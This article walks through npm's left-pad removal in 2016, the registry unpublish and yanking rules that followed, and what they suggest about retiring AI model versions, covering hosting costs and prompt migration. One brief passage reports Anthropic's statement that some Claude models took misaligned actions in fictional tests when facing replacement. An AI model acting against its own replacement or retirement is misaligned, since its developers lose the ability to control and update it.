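# Withdrawing AI model versions: what npm's unpublish rule after left-pad can and cannot teach

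## What happened when left-pad was removed from npm?

On 22 March 2016, a programmer named Azer Koçulu removed an eleven-line package called left-pad from npm, the public registry where JavaScript developers get reusable code. Thousands of projects that relied on it stopped building. The company that runs npm restored the package about two and a half hours after the failures began, and a week later it announced limits on authors' power to remove packages that others use.

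AI developers also retire old model versions, and other people's products rely on those versions much as the broken projects relied on left-pad. This makes npm's response an obvious precedent to consider for model withdrawals. To judge how well it fits, we first need to understand how such a small file became so important.

### Registries, dependents and pins

npm is a package registry, a public store from which build tools download reusable code by name and version. It mainly serves Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. A private company, npm, Inc., ran the registry in 2016. The tool that downloads the code to a developer's machine is also called npm.

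A developer who wants a package lists its name in a file called package.json, and npm downloads it. That package has its own package.json, which may list further packages, and npm downloads those too, continuing until it has every package listed. *A single Node of failure* (2016), LWN.net's article on the incident, calls this standard operating procedure among Node.js developers.

A dependent is a project, product or person that relies on a package, directly or through something else that relies on it. Indirect dependence can leave a project needing code that nobody working on it chose. According to licenses.dev, a site that lists what packages bring with them, installing a later release of babel-core, the core of a tool that translates newer JavaScript into older JavaScript, also installs 49 other packages.

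An npm version has three numbers, for major, minor and patch releases, and a developer can accept a range of versions. Kansas State University's *Dependencies*, a textbook chapter, explains the notation with made-up packages. A request for ^1.1.0 matches version 1.2.1 but not 2.1.1. A request for ~4.3.2 is tighter, and matches 4.3.4 but not 4.4.0. A request for plain 2.1.3 matches only that version, and making such a request is called pinning. Developers pin so that a stranger's update cannot change their program unexpectedly, but pinning also rules out every substitute, however good.

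Pinning also covers only the packages on a developer's own list. As SurviveJS's *Managing Dependencies* points out, the dependencies of those packages can still change. npm's remedy was the lockfile, a record of every version the tool installed at every level, but that came with version 5 of the tool, and in March 2016 developers were still on version 3. A lockfile would not have helped much the day left-pad was removed anyway, because it records which versions to fetch and where from but holds no copy of the code.

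### The afternoon of 22 March

The dispute began over a different package, kik, a small tool Koçulu had published for setting up new Node.js projects. Kik Interactive, the company behind a messaging app with more than 200 million users, wanted the name. When the two sides could not agree by email, Kik asked npm to step in. npm gave the name to Kik, reasoning that people who typed "npm install kik" would expect code from the messaging company.

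In its account the next day, npm argued that that decision alone would have broken nothing. Under its dispute policy, the old package normally stays on the registry, and the new owner starts from a version number that signals incompatible changes, so anyone using Koçulu's kik would still have found it. According to npm, things broke because Koçulu then unpublished kik and 272 other packages, including left-pad. Unpublishing removes a package version from the registry so that nobody can download it there.

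Other accounts differ on parts of this. According to *A single Node of failure*, it was npm's founder, Isaac Schlueter, who unpublished kik. In *left-pad*, Koçulu (2024) put the number of packages at more than 350 and denied that the removal was sudden. By his account, he asked npm to take his packages down, set no deadline, and was given a script by npm that removed them all at once. He also recalled that he could not have foreseen the damage, because npm displayed no usage figures and nine in ten of his projects showed almost no activity on GitHub, where he kept the source code.

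npm's complaint was that Koçulu gave no warning to the developers of dependent projects. Both things can be true. Koçulu had told the registry, and nobody had told the people downstream, whom he says he could not see.

left-pad itself does almost nothing. It adds characters to the front of a piece of text until the text reaches a set length, so that 17 becomes 00017. But Babel (the translation tool mentioned above) relied on it, as did React, a popular framework for building web pages. Shortly after 2:30 pm Pacific time npm began to see hundreds of failures a minute, as dependents, and their dependents in turn, requested a package that was no longer there. The failures hit people who were building or installing software. *A single Node of failure* found no sign of major interruptions to live services, which makes sense, because a program already installed had its own copy of left-pad.

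Within ten minutes another developer, Cameron Westland, had published a functionally identical left-pad. npm's registry record, *left-pad* (2014), lists the new release at 2:42 pm Pacific. Westland could do this because left-pad's licence let anyone republish the code, and npm let anyone take over an abandoned name as long as they didn't reuse the old package's version numbers. Westland numbered the release 1.0.0.

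The errors went on. Many projects reached left-pad through line-numbers, a package by Simon Lydell that puts line numbers in front of the lines of a text. Lydell, in *line-numbers*, listed a single dependency: left-pad, at exactly 0.0.3. For a developer using Babel, the chain at about 2:45 pm looked like this:

| Dependent | Package it requires | Versions accepted | On the registry? |
|---|---|---|---|
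| The developer's project | babel-core | whichever the developer chose | Yes |
| babel-core | line-numbers | 0.2.0 or later, below 0.3.0 | Yes, 0.2.0 |
| line-numbers 0.2.0 | left-pad | 0.0.3 only | No, only 1.0.0 |

The registry had working code under the right name, but the installation still failed because the version number didn't match. The developer at the top of the table could do little about it from their own package.json, since the pin was in Lydell's file, two steps down the dependency chain. At 2:51 pm Westland tried again with version 0.0.9, which would satisfy a range such as ~0.0.3 but not a pin to an exact version.

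The rule against reusing version numbers protects projects that pin a specific version. Without it, anyone could have uploaded new code as left-pad 0.0.3, and an attacker could have put malicious code into thousands of projects that afternoon. The rule also meant that only npm could now repair the dependency chain at left-pad itself. After conferring with Westland, npm announced at 4:05 pm that it would restore the original 0.0.3. It finished at 4:55 pm, using a backup because its normal system had no way to republish a removed version. The company called the step unprecedented. Laurie Voss, then its chief technology officer, described a conflict between the interests of npm's users and the wishes of one author, and sided with the users.

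The next day, Lydell also repaired the dependency chain from the middle by updating line-numbers, which sat between Babel and left-pad. The changelog in Socket's *line-numbers* lists version 0.2.1, dated 23 March, which accepts left-pad ^1.0.1. Babel already accepted any 0.2 release of line-numbers, so its users could get the fix without any change from Babel's developers. Lydell then marked line-numbers as deprecated. The readme in *line-numbers* calls it "a rather silly package" and advises people to copy its twenty or so lines instead.

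Meanwhile, volunteers had taken over the names of Koçulu's other packages about as quickly as Westland took over left-pad. Some republished the original code, and others uploaded empty packages so that no one could publish malware under names that existing projects still depended on.

### Model versions and the ways to withdraw them

AI models raise the same problems of names and versions. A model version is one trained model offered under a fixed, often dated, identifier, such as Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. A developer who puts that full identifier in a program has pinned the model. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different version over time. Anthropic's alias claude-sonnet-4-5, for example, points to the most recent dated version of that model. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes Gemini aliases that switch automatically to the latest stable version.

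An alias resembles an npm version range, since either can bring in a newer version without the developer editing a file. However, the developer sets the limits of a range, while the provider sets those of an alias. A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. Since its 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used undated names, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, for fixed versions, and it describes the belief that these names switch to newer versions as a common misconception.

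An alias can also be shut down along with the version behind it. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the name gpt-5-mini would keep working after gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 was shut down, and whether they could safely switch to the alias. OpenAI's current schedule lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

Programs that were already installed in 2016 kept working because they contained a copy of left-pad. Most of the models that businesses build on are hosted models, which run on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. A product built on a hosted model contains only the model's name, so it has to call the provider over a network every time it uses the model. Open weights are trained model parameters (the numbers that training produces) published for anyone to download and run. They are more like packages, because anyone who has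 downloaded them can keep using them after the original page disappears.

A withdrawal is any act that makes a released model version unavailable. A retirement is a withdrawal on an announced date, usually to make room for newer models. Anthropic told developers on 5 June 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. Requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A suspension is a withdrawal that may be reversed. A withdrawal can change from one kind to the other after it happens. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT at once, then restored some after users complained, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

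In a rollback, the provider replaces a new version with the previous one. If Tuesday's update has a fault, the provider points the alias back at Monday's model, and users of the alias may not notice the change. A recall is an attempt to take back a model that others already have, including copies. Koçulu's removal of left-pad stopped downloads from npm but didn't affect installed copies or the source code on GitHub, so it was not a recall.

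The word "deprecate" means one thing on npm and another among AI providers. On npm, deprecating a package adds a warning that the tool prints at installation before installing the package as usual. npm's *Deprecating and undeprecating packages or package versions* strongly recommends this over unpublishing. Every version of left-pad is now deprecated, with a note telling developers to use JavaScript's built-in padding function, but every version can still be downloaded, including 0.0.3.

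When an AI provider deprecates a model, it is usually announcing that the model will be shut down. OpenAI uses the word for a model that will be retired but works until then. Anthropic's current definition is similar, but under an earlier one, in its *Model Deprecations*, a deprecated model closed to new customers at once and stayed open to existing ones until retirement. In October 2026, Google deprecated one of its image models without announcing a shutdown date, which is closer to how npm uses the word. A developer who knows the word from npm could easily mistake a shutdown notice for advice.

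npm had a good deal of luck in what it had to restore. Even left-pad's last release, longer than the one Koçulu removed, unpacks to less than ten kilobytes. The licence allowed anyone to republish it, npm had a backup, and once the old file was back under its old number the pinned projects could build again. All of that still took two and a half hours. What follows where the thing removed is a model, and nobody can put it back so cheaply?

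## What does npm's unpublish rule allow, and where does it fail?

Before left-pad, an npm author could remove any version of a package at any time, even if others relied on it. npm kept the unpublish command afterwards because authors sometimes have good reason to use it, such as when they have uploaded a test or accidentally published private code. According to npm's *Incident report* (2018), handling deletion requests took up most of the support team's time in a typical week. Since left-pad, npm has more than once changed who decides whether a version can be removed.

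### The rule of March 2016

Under the rule that npm announced a week after left-pad, an author could immediately remove a version less than 24 hours old, even if other packages already relied on it. For an older version, the unpublish command failed with a message to contact npm's support staff. The staff then checked whether the removal would break anyone else's installation. If it would, they refused, and the author could either hand the package to a new owner or ask the developers of dependent packages to stop using it.

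When an author removed every version of a package, npm put a placeholder under the name. This stopped a stranger from taking the name and sending new code to people still requesting the old package. Anyone who wanted the name had to ask npm, which expected to grant most requests.

npm explained all this with invented developers. Brenna maintains supertools, which has many dependents and about two million downloads a month. She publishes version 1.0.0, finds a huge vulnerability in it an hour later, and removes it without asking anyone. Embarrassed, she wants to remove the older versions too, but those are past 24 hours, so she has to talk to support. In the end she transfers the package to someone else.

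Supreet maintains fab-framework-plugin, which has about 5,000 downloads a month. Most of its dependents request ^1.0.0. He finds serious bugs in version 1.0.0, which is too old for him to remove himself, so he publishes a repaired 1.0.1. Every dependent accepts 1.0.1, so npm's staff agree to delete 1.0.0. Staff could delete a version of a package that had dependents, as long as nobody's installation broke. They would have refused if even one dependent had required exactly 1.0.0, with a pin like the one in line-numbers.

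Charlotte's package superfoo has no dependents on the registry. A consultancy called Cool Kids Club has been building private applications on it for years, but the rule doesn't count private applications as dependents. Charlotte burns out and insists that npm remove the package. npm deprecates it instead, and the consultancy sees the warning and republishes the code as coolfoo. This works out for Cool Kids Club because a member of npm's staff chooses deprecation over removal, since the rule gives the consultancy no standing to object.

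### The rule since January 2020

By January 2020 npm had lengthened the first window from 24 hours to 72. It had also attached a condition: an author could remove a new package only if no other package in the public registry depended on it. Older packages still went to the support staff, and these had become their most common request. npm (2020) therefore turned the staff's own decision procedure into an automatic check. An author can now remove an older package, or one version of it, without asking anyone, if

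- no other package in the public registry depends on it,
- it had fewer than 300 downloads over the last week, and
- it has a single owner.

npm gave little argument for the number. It wrote that in its experience 300 was the right threshold for automating removals safely, and it offered no figures. It required a single owner out of caution, because no human would be reviewing the request. In 2020 an author whose package failed the check could still write to support. npm now recommends that such authors deprecate the package.

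Left-pad would fail today's check. It had been on the registry since 2014, well past the 72-hour window. Other public packages depended on it, and line-numbers alone would have been enough to block the removal. On the afternoon it disappeared, npm was getting hundreds of failed requests a minute, so left-pad would have passed 300 downloads within minutes. InfoQ (2016) concluded that the original rule would also have prevented the removal, because Koçulu would have had to contact support and support would have refused.

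Under today's rule, Koçulu could probably still have removed many of his other packages. By his own account, most were almost inactive, and any with no public dependents and few downloads would pass the check. That result is fair, because he could mostly leave npm while Babel's users kept the eleven lines they need. However, the rule doesn't stop an angry owner from publishing a deliberately useless new version, which would reach every dependent whose version range accepts it.

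Brenna might be worse off now than she was in 2016, because she could remove her hour-old release only if no public package depended on it. npm states this condition for the package as a whole, but developers who ran into it in 2023 reported that npm blocks removal of a version when another package depends on that version. If so, Brenna could probably still withdraw 1.0.0, since few dependents would have accepted a new major version within the hour. But if the vulnerability were in 0.3.2, a patch that many dependents' version ranges accept automatically, she would have to either deprecate it, publish a repaired 0.3.3 and hope people updated, or appeal to npm. The stricter window protects builds, but it can keep an author from withdrawing a dangerous version she has just released to many people.

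### Fixed version numbers and warnings

The 2016 and 2020 rules both keep the ban on reusing version numbers, which had prevented anyone from uploading new code as left-pad 0.0.3. npm reasoned in 2018 that removing a version is bad for the people who depend on it, but that putting different code under the same name and number is worse. A missing package produces an error, while a substituted one may go unnoticed until it has done damage.

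npm's preference for deprecation follows from the same concern for people who have already built on a package. It calls deprecation "a good compromise between reliability and author control". If the author deprecates the whole package, npm also drops it from its search results, so that fewer new people find it.

A deprecation warning only helps if somebody reads it. In April 2023 the maintainers of codecov, a package on PyPI (the Python language's equivalent of npm), deleted it after a long deprecation period. Many users didn't know the period had begun, because they ran codecov inside automated build systems, where warnings are hard to notice in the logs. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024), a proposal to limit deletion on PyPI, lists this among several deletions that caused widespread breakage. The maintainers later published a new release under the old name but didn't restore the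 deleted ones, so builds that pinned an old version stayed broken.

### Who counts as a dependent?

npm can see which public packages depend on which, but it can't see private applications. For Cool Kids Club, today's rule is actually harsher than the 2016 one. If superfoo had a single owner and few downloads, Charlotte could now remove it alone, and nobody at npm would look at the request or suggest a warning first. The consultancy could install superfoo forty times a day and still stay under the threshold of 300 a week.

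The download count is the only protection private users have left, and it is a poor measure of need. Woodruff and Challande considered a download threshold for PyPI but rejected it, arguing that a fixed number would not allow for niche packages that matter a great deal to their few users. They added that a package with low recent downloads may still be crucial for maintaining older systems.

Counting public dependents has the opposite weakness, since anyone can publish a dependent package. In the week npm announced the 2016 rule, some developers published packages that depended on every package in the registry, so that each would have at least one dependent. npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) says the company removed them on 30 March because they did nothing except depend on other packages, which broke its terms of use, and because installing one could fill a user's hard drive.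 npm also said the packages would not have made unpublishing impossible, because a package that broke the terms was not a valid dependent.

That was a good answer while people checked the requests, but by the end of 2023 the check was automatic. On 29 December that year, a few developers published, as a joke, a package called "everything" that was meant to install the entire public registry. npm limited each package to 800 dependencies, so they divided more than 2.5 million packages into 3,246 groups, put those groups into five larger ones, and made "everything" depend on the five.

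*The package that broke npm (accidentally)*, by one of the developers, explains that they had overlooked the effect of requesting each package with a star, which accepts any version. npm's check therefore found a dependent for every version of every package, and authors across the registry could no longer unpublish anything. The group couldn't remove "everything" either, because its packages depended on one another in a circle.

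This happened over the holidays, and GitHub, which now runs npm, didn't contact the group until 2 January. The following night it told SC Media (2024) that it had resolved the dependency problem and was removing the packages because it found they violated its policy against disrupting other users. GitHub had some warning of this kind of problem. In January 2023 npm had removed a similar package, no-one-left-behind, but more than 33,000 of its sub-packages had stayed on the registry.

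Evan Boehs, one of the developers behind "everything", pointed out that an attacker could use the same trick to keep accidentally published sensitive information online, by publishing packages that depend on it. The developer Matt Lucock blamed the people who had abused the registry, not the unpublish rules. GitHub in effect sided with Lucock, since it responded by enforcing its policies.

The group's own suggestion was that npm should either forbid star requests or stop counting them. This would prevent another accident on the same scale, but it wouldn't do much about the attack Boehs described. An attacker needs only one package, and can request the leaked version by its exact number. Woodruff and Challande saw a problem with the principle itself: counting dependents lets anybody who adds a dependency on a project prevent its deletion, which reverses the usual relationship between an owner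 and a user. (They had a practical objection as well. A Python package can work out its dependencies by running code, so PyPI often doesn't know what they are.)

npm's automatic rule works only if package authors can appeal to a person, who can easily deal with a false dependent. An author with leaked data, for example, can write to support, and support can ignore the false dependent. But over New Year 2024, nobody answered for several days.

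### Copies that npm can't remove

Even a successful removal doesn't undo a leak. npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* explains that several thousand mirrors run by other people copy every public package within two or three seconds. npm notifies the mirrors when an author unpublishes a package, but it cannot make them delete their copies. After 24 hours, so many copies exist that npm describes removal as a purely cosmetic change.

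npm's advice is to assume that the information is public and to change any password or key it contained. One of its 2016 examples makes the same point. An employee named Tef accidentally publishes a private company package called "secrets" and removes it within minutes, well inside the window. Tef still spends the rest of the evening resetting passwords and apologising to colleagues.

Removing a new version within the first 24 or 72 hours breaks little, because few people have built anything on it yet. But an author can't rely on that window to take something back, since other people may have had copies almost from the start.

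### Yanking and retracting

On npm, an author must choose between leaving a package fully available with a warning and removing it altogether. Several other registries offer a middle option called yanking, which hides a version from new users but lets projects already pinned to it keep downloading it.

*PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019) proposed yanking for PyPI because maintainers who discovered a broken release had two bad options. If they left it up, new users would keep installing it. If they deleted it, they would break projects that had pinned it and were working fine, perhaps because the fault never affected them. Stufft wanted a person trying to install a yanked file today to fail as if it were gone, but a computer repeating an old instruction to succeed. An owner can reverse a yank, whereas package authors on npm cannot reverse an unpublish.

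Registries implement this idea differently. According to PyPI's *Yanking*, installers skip a yanked release unless it is the only one that matches a request for an exact version. Rust's *cargo-yank(1)* explains that on crates.io, the Rust registry, a project needs an existing lockfile to keep using a yanked version, even if it requests that exact version, and that a new project without a lockfile gets an error if no other version fits.

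The Go language's tool normally downloads code through a mirror run by Google, which keeps copies where it can, so a release may survive there after its author deletes the original. An author can retract a release by publishing a new version that lists it as retracted. Go's tool then won't automatically upgrade anyone to the retracted version. Replying to Binet (2021) in *how to purge invalid tags from GOPROXY?*, Jay Conrod explained that retracted versions stay available to people who already depend on them, and that their version numbers can't be reused.

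| What the owner does | A new project that accepts a range of versions | A project that requests exactly this version, with no lockfile | A project whose lockfile or saved requirements name this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublishes on npm | Gets another version, if one fits | Fails | Fails |
| Deprecates on npm | Can still get it, with a warning | Gets it, with a warning | Gets it, with a warning |
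| Yanks on PyPI | Gets another version, if one fits | Gets it | Gets it |
| Yanks on crates.io | Gets another version, if one fits | Fails | Gets it |
| Retracts in Go | Gets another version when it asks for the latest | Gets it | Gets it |

These differences would have mattered on 22 March 2016. If Koçulu had yanked left-pad under PyPI's system, Babel's users would have noticed nothing, because line-numbers requested exactly version 0.0.3 and would have received it. Under the crates.io system, their installations would have failed much as they did that day, because npm's lockfile didn't exist yet. Rust's advice to publish a compatible replacement before yanking wouldn't have helped either, because line-numbers would not have accepted any other version.

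Go's mirror would probably have kept left-pad available whatever Koçulu did, which is better for dependents than for authors. DeVault (2021), in *proxy.golang.org allows many Go packages to be silently broken*, complained that a cache that never expires can hide that a package has broken at its source. But according to Go, the mirror does not save everything forever, and it keeps only a temporary copy of code for which it can't detect a suitable licence.

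Yanking hasn't settled when owners should be able to delete a package. crates.io now lets them do so under conditions much like npm's (Bieniek, 2025, *crates.io*). An owner can delete a package, or crate, within 72 hours of publishing it. After that, the crate must have a single owner, no dependents on crates.io, and fewer than 500 downloads for each month since it was published. Unlike npm, crates.io doesn't require a crate to have no dependents during the first 72 hours, so a Rust developer in Brenna's position could delete a new crate even if others had started to use it.

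PyPI did not restrict deletion when Woodruff and Challande proposed allowing it for only 72 hours. Under their proposal, owners could only yank a release after that, unless it was a pre-release version. Their best example may be atomicwrites, whose maintainer deleted it in July 2022 to remove a "critical" label PyPI had given it, without realising that every past release would go too. The deletion broke pytest, a testing tool, among other projects, and PyPI's administrators had to restore the package by hand. Woodruff and Challande compared 13 registries, of which nine restricted or forbade deletion by owners and nine had some form of yanking. They withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after discussion made clear that Python's process for technical proposals was not necessarily the right place to set PyPI's policy.

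### Malware and legal takedowns

The rules so far apply to a package's owner. When a registry finds that a package is malicious, it can remove the package even if dependents object. npm says that it confirms the malware report is valid, removes the package, publishes a placeholder and issues a security advisory. It does not first check who would be affected. The npm-cli-docs page, for example, now has a notice from npm that the package contained malicious code and that the security team removed it.

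npm has removed malicious versions of a package even when many others depended on it. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a package with more than 100 million downloads a week, and published two malicious versions. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, counted 174,000 packages that depend on axios. Another maintainer, who lacked the permissions to shut the attacker out, contacted npm, which removed both versions about three hours after the first appeared.

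The removal did little harm to projects that depend on axios, because the clean releases were still available. A project that requested ^1.13.6 could have received the malicious 1.14.1 during the attack, and would have received the clean 1.14.0 afterwards. A removal can do more harm when the registry removes a whole package or the wrong one.

npm did the latter on 6 January 2018. A spammer had copied the description of a legitimate package by a developer called floatdrop, npm's software flagged floatdrop as an associate of the spammer, and a staff member acted on the flag without looking further. All 102 of floatdrop's packages disappeared, some of them heavily used. npm says that the mistake became clear within 60 seconds, although by its own timeline it began restoring the packages 41 minutes after the deletion. In the meantime, other users had published new packages under eleven of the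 missing names, because npm didn't yet leave placeholders when it removed spam. Ten of these were exact copies of the missing code and the eleventh contained text from the Bible. npm was lucky again.

npm sensibly introduced a 24-hour wait before anyone else could publish under a deleted name, and required a second person to help review urgent removals outside working hours. It also concluded that the staff member would have seen the error immediately if the screen had shown how old the packages were and how many dependents they had. I think this is a better use of a dependents count than a veto, because a large number gives the reviewer a reason to look twice without forbidding the removal.

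Legal complaints also bypass the dependents test. npm has a takedown policy for copyright and sends privacy complaints to a separate team. Rust's documentation warns that yanking may not be enough if a package infringes copyright or contains personal data, and tells owners to contact the registry. A reply in the Rust forum thread *cargo purge package on crates.io* says the crates.io team can remove a package completely in such cases.

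Registries are much less willing to remove code that is merely vulnerable, meaning it has a flaw an attacker could exploit. PyPI suggests that maintainers consider yanking a release with a security vulnerability. Rust prefers them to publish an advisory, because yanking disrupts dependents whether or not the flaw affects them. Either way, projects that already use the vulnerable version can still download it.

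Since July 2026, npm has also tried to catch malware before anybody can depend on it. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm scans each new package before making it available, which typically takes about five minutes. It may then publish the package, hold it for human review, or block it, and the publisher may be able to appeal a block. Authors cannot unpublish or deprecate a version during the scan, so someone in Tef's position would have to wait, but nobody could install the package in the meantime.

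## Why is a withdrawn model harder to replace or restore than a package?

Registries can tolerate some mistaken removals because somebody can usually put the code back, as happened with left-pad and floatdrop's packages. Only the provider can restore a hosted model whose weights are secret, and it has to pay for the chips that run the model for as long as the model stays available. Customers who switch to a newer model get different answers to the same requests, and those who trained their own version of the old model may lose that version.

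### Who has the weights

Anyone who had installed left-pad had both a copy of the code and permission to republish it. A customer of a closed model, meaning one whose provider doesn't publish the weights, has neither. The customer sends text and gets text back. They could save the answers and train another model to imitate them, but that model would only be a substitute for the original.

Using a model through a cloud company doesn't avoid the problem. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* how their employer Verint, which sells customer-service software, replaces the models in its products. Many of those models are proprietary or too large for Verint to run, so it relies on companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google to host them. About once a year, one of these platforms is due to retire a model, and Verint has to switch every product that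 uses it to another model.

In the left-pad dispute, npm was a third party with its own backup, so it could overrule the author on users' behalf. With a closed model, the author and the registry are often the same company. If that company withdraws a model, nobody else has both a copy and a reason to take the users' side.

The nearest thing to npm's backup is the provider's own archive. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small, low-cost first step that leaves it able to bring past models back. It also tells developers that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. However, the promise doesn't entitle customers to have a model restored, and it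 doesn't cover what happens to the weights if Anthropic closes.

Two of Anthropic's reasons for the promise do not apply to packages. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took misaligned actions (ones their developers would not want) when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic thinks that handling retirements in ways models find less concerning could reduce this risk. It also thinks models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though it considers this speculative.

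### Storing a model and running it

Keeping an idle hosted model available takes far more resources than keeping a package that nobody downloads. The package occupies a few kilobytes of a registry's disk space, while the model has to stay loaded in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, to answer at once.

To illustrate the difference with made-up figures, suppose a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte a month, and an accelerator costs $3 an hour. One running copy needs eight accelerators, each holding 125 gigabytes of the weights. The provider runs two copies in case one fails.

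| What the provider does | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the weights | 1,000 GB × $0.02 × 12 months | $240 |
| Runs one copy for eight hours a week | 8 chips × $3 × 8 hours × 52 weeks | About $10,000 |
| Runs two copies all the time | 16 chips × $3 × 8,760 hours | About $420,000 |

These prices are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Running two copies all year costs about 1,750 times as much as storing the weights. If storage cost five times as much and accelerators a third as much, the ratio would still be more than 100 to 1.

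A large provider could easily afford $420,000 for one old model. But it would have to pay again for each additional model, and Anthropic reports that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves. The chips also have other uses, and Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones.

Providers keep changing the software that runs their models, and each old model they keep available is one more that a change can break. Engineers have to test it, patch security flaws in the software around it, and move it to new chips when the old ones are replaced. npm, by contrast, can keep serving the same file for decades and leave developers to make it work.

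Few people need an old model at full speed around the clock, though. A provider could load the weights only when someone books a session, or run several old models in turn on one set of chips. In the made-up example, running one copy for eight hours a week costs about 2% as much as the full service. The provider would still have to do the engineering work, and users would have to wait.

That would suit a researcher who wants to repeat an old experiment, but not a product like Verint's, which helps call-centre staff during conversations with customers. Casey and colleagues rejected one replacement because it typically took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to answer, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the old model.

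Anthropic has tried keeping a retired model partly available. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it on its chat site, claude.ai, for all paying users. Developers can also apply to use the model in their programs, and Anthropic intends to approve applications liberally. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of the model's character, and it has not committed to doing the same for every model.

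Opus 3 shows that a provider can choose to keep a retired model available. But a developer choosing a model today can't know whether the provider will do the same for that model when it is retired.

### A successor that answers differently

Westland's replacement for left-pad did the right thing under the wrong version number. A successor to a model usually has the opposite problem. The developer puts the new name in the request, the provider accepts it, and the answers come back different. (Changing the code is a separate job, and *When the Model Retires* (2026) studies it in open-source applications.)

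Anyone can check a replacement for left-pad, because everyone agrees on what the package should do. There is no complete description of a language model's behavior to check a replacement against. Developers learn how a model behaves by trial and error, and write their prompts, the instructions they send with each request, to suit it. Over time, the prompts come to depend on that particular model's behavior.

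Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how this affected Tursio, their company's search tool for business databases. Tursio turns a question in ordinary English into database operations, using an average of 33 language model calls per question. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the OpenAI model Tursio was built on. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

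Many of the failures were small misreadings. GPT-4.1 didn't sort the results for a question about "the last three months", and it simplified column names so that they no longer matched the database. GPT-4.5-preview had the same problems and sometimes added remarks that Tursio's software couldn't read. OpenAI had warned in its GPT-4.1 guide that old prompts might not work immediately, because the model follows instructions more closely and infers unstated rules less readily. OpenAI presented this change as an improvement, but it broke prompts that relied on the old model to infer what they left out.

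Tursio's developers rewrote the prompts, which grew from a few lines to a page, and all the tests then passed on GPT-4.1. Their first migration took a couple of months, and they say their new procedure cuts that to a couple of weeks.

The original score of 100% overstates how good GPT-4-32k is, because the developers had fitted their prompts to it. But any business that has to leave a model has also fitted its prompts to that model.

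A newer model can also be better on average but worse at the task a particular customer cares about. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They changed only the model's name in the request, and asked each question 50 times because a model's answers vary. They counted a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was too large to plausibly be due to chance.

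| Switch | Type of question | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
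| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

To check that these weren't sampling noise, Xu and Wu shuffled the model labels on the answers 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. In at least 95% of the shuffles for each comparison, the method found no reliable changes.

A customer who tried each question only once would miss much of this. Across all their comparisons, including a direct switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, Xu and Wu found 202 cases in which answers to a question became reliably worse. When they picked one answer at random from each model, the answer went from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 cases, and in ten the new model appeared to have improved.

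Xu and Wu chose tests that these models often fail, so a business with easier tasks may see fewer changes. They also studied only one provider. Still, a customer can't conclude from a good average score alone that a switch is safe.

Some of the damage is to the format of answers. On the instruction-following questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below under marking that allowed small differences in layout. Those differences might not matter to a person reading the answers, but they would cause a program that expects an exact layout to fail.

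When Verint looked for a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku, it needed a model that could answer in XML, a format that labels each part of a text. Casey and colleagues dropped two of OpenAI's open-weight models because the models couldn't produce XML consistently. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had similar trouble until the team added a few examples to the prompt.

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* also reports that instructions about meaning carry over reliably between models, while instructions about format need more work. In its tests on 128,000 labelled examples, automatically translated prompts matched those written by experts, with 97% less manual trial and error. If that holds for other kinds of work, replacing a model will take much less work.

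### How well old prompts carry over

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how many points a new model loses when a developer keeps the old model's prompt instead of using the best prompt for the new one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.27% with a prompt written for GPT-4o and 98.37% with the best prompt found for o3, a loss of 6.10 points.

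However, GPT-4o had scored 91.10% with its own prompt. A business that switched to o3 without changing its prompt would have gained about one point, though it could have gained seven. For someone who has just lost a model, how the replacement compares with the old model matters more than the best score it could reach.

Other switches were much worse. With GPT-4o's prompt, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 68.70%. Wang and colleagues' method for converting prompts raised that to 79.88%, still well below the score the business would have started with. Part of the gap is there because Llama is a weaker model, and no prompt can fix that.

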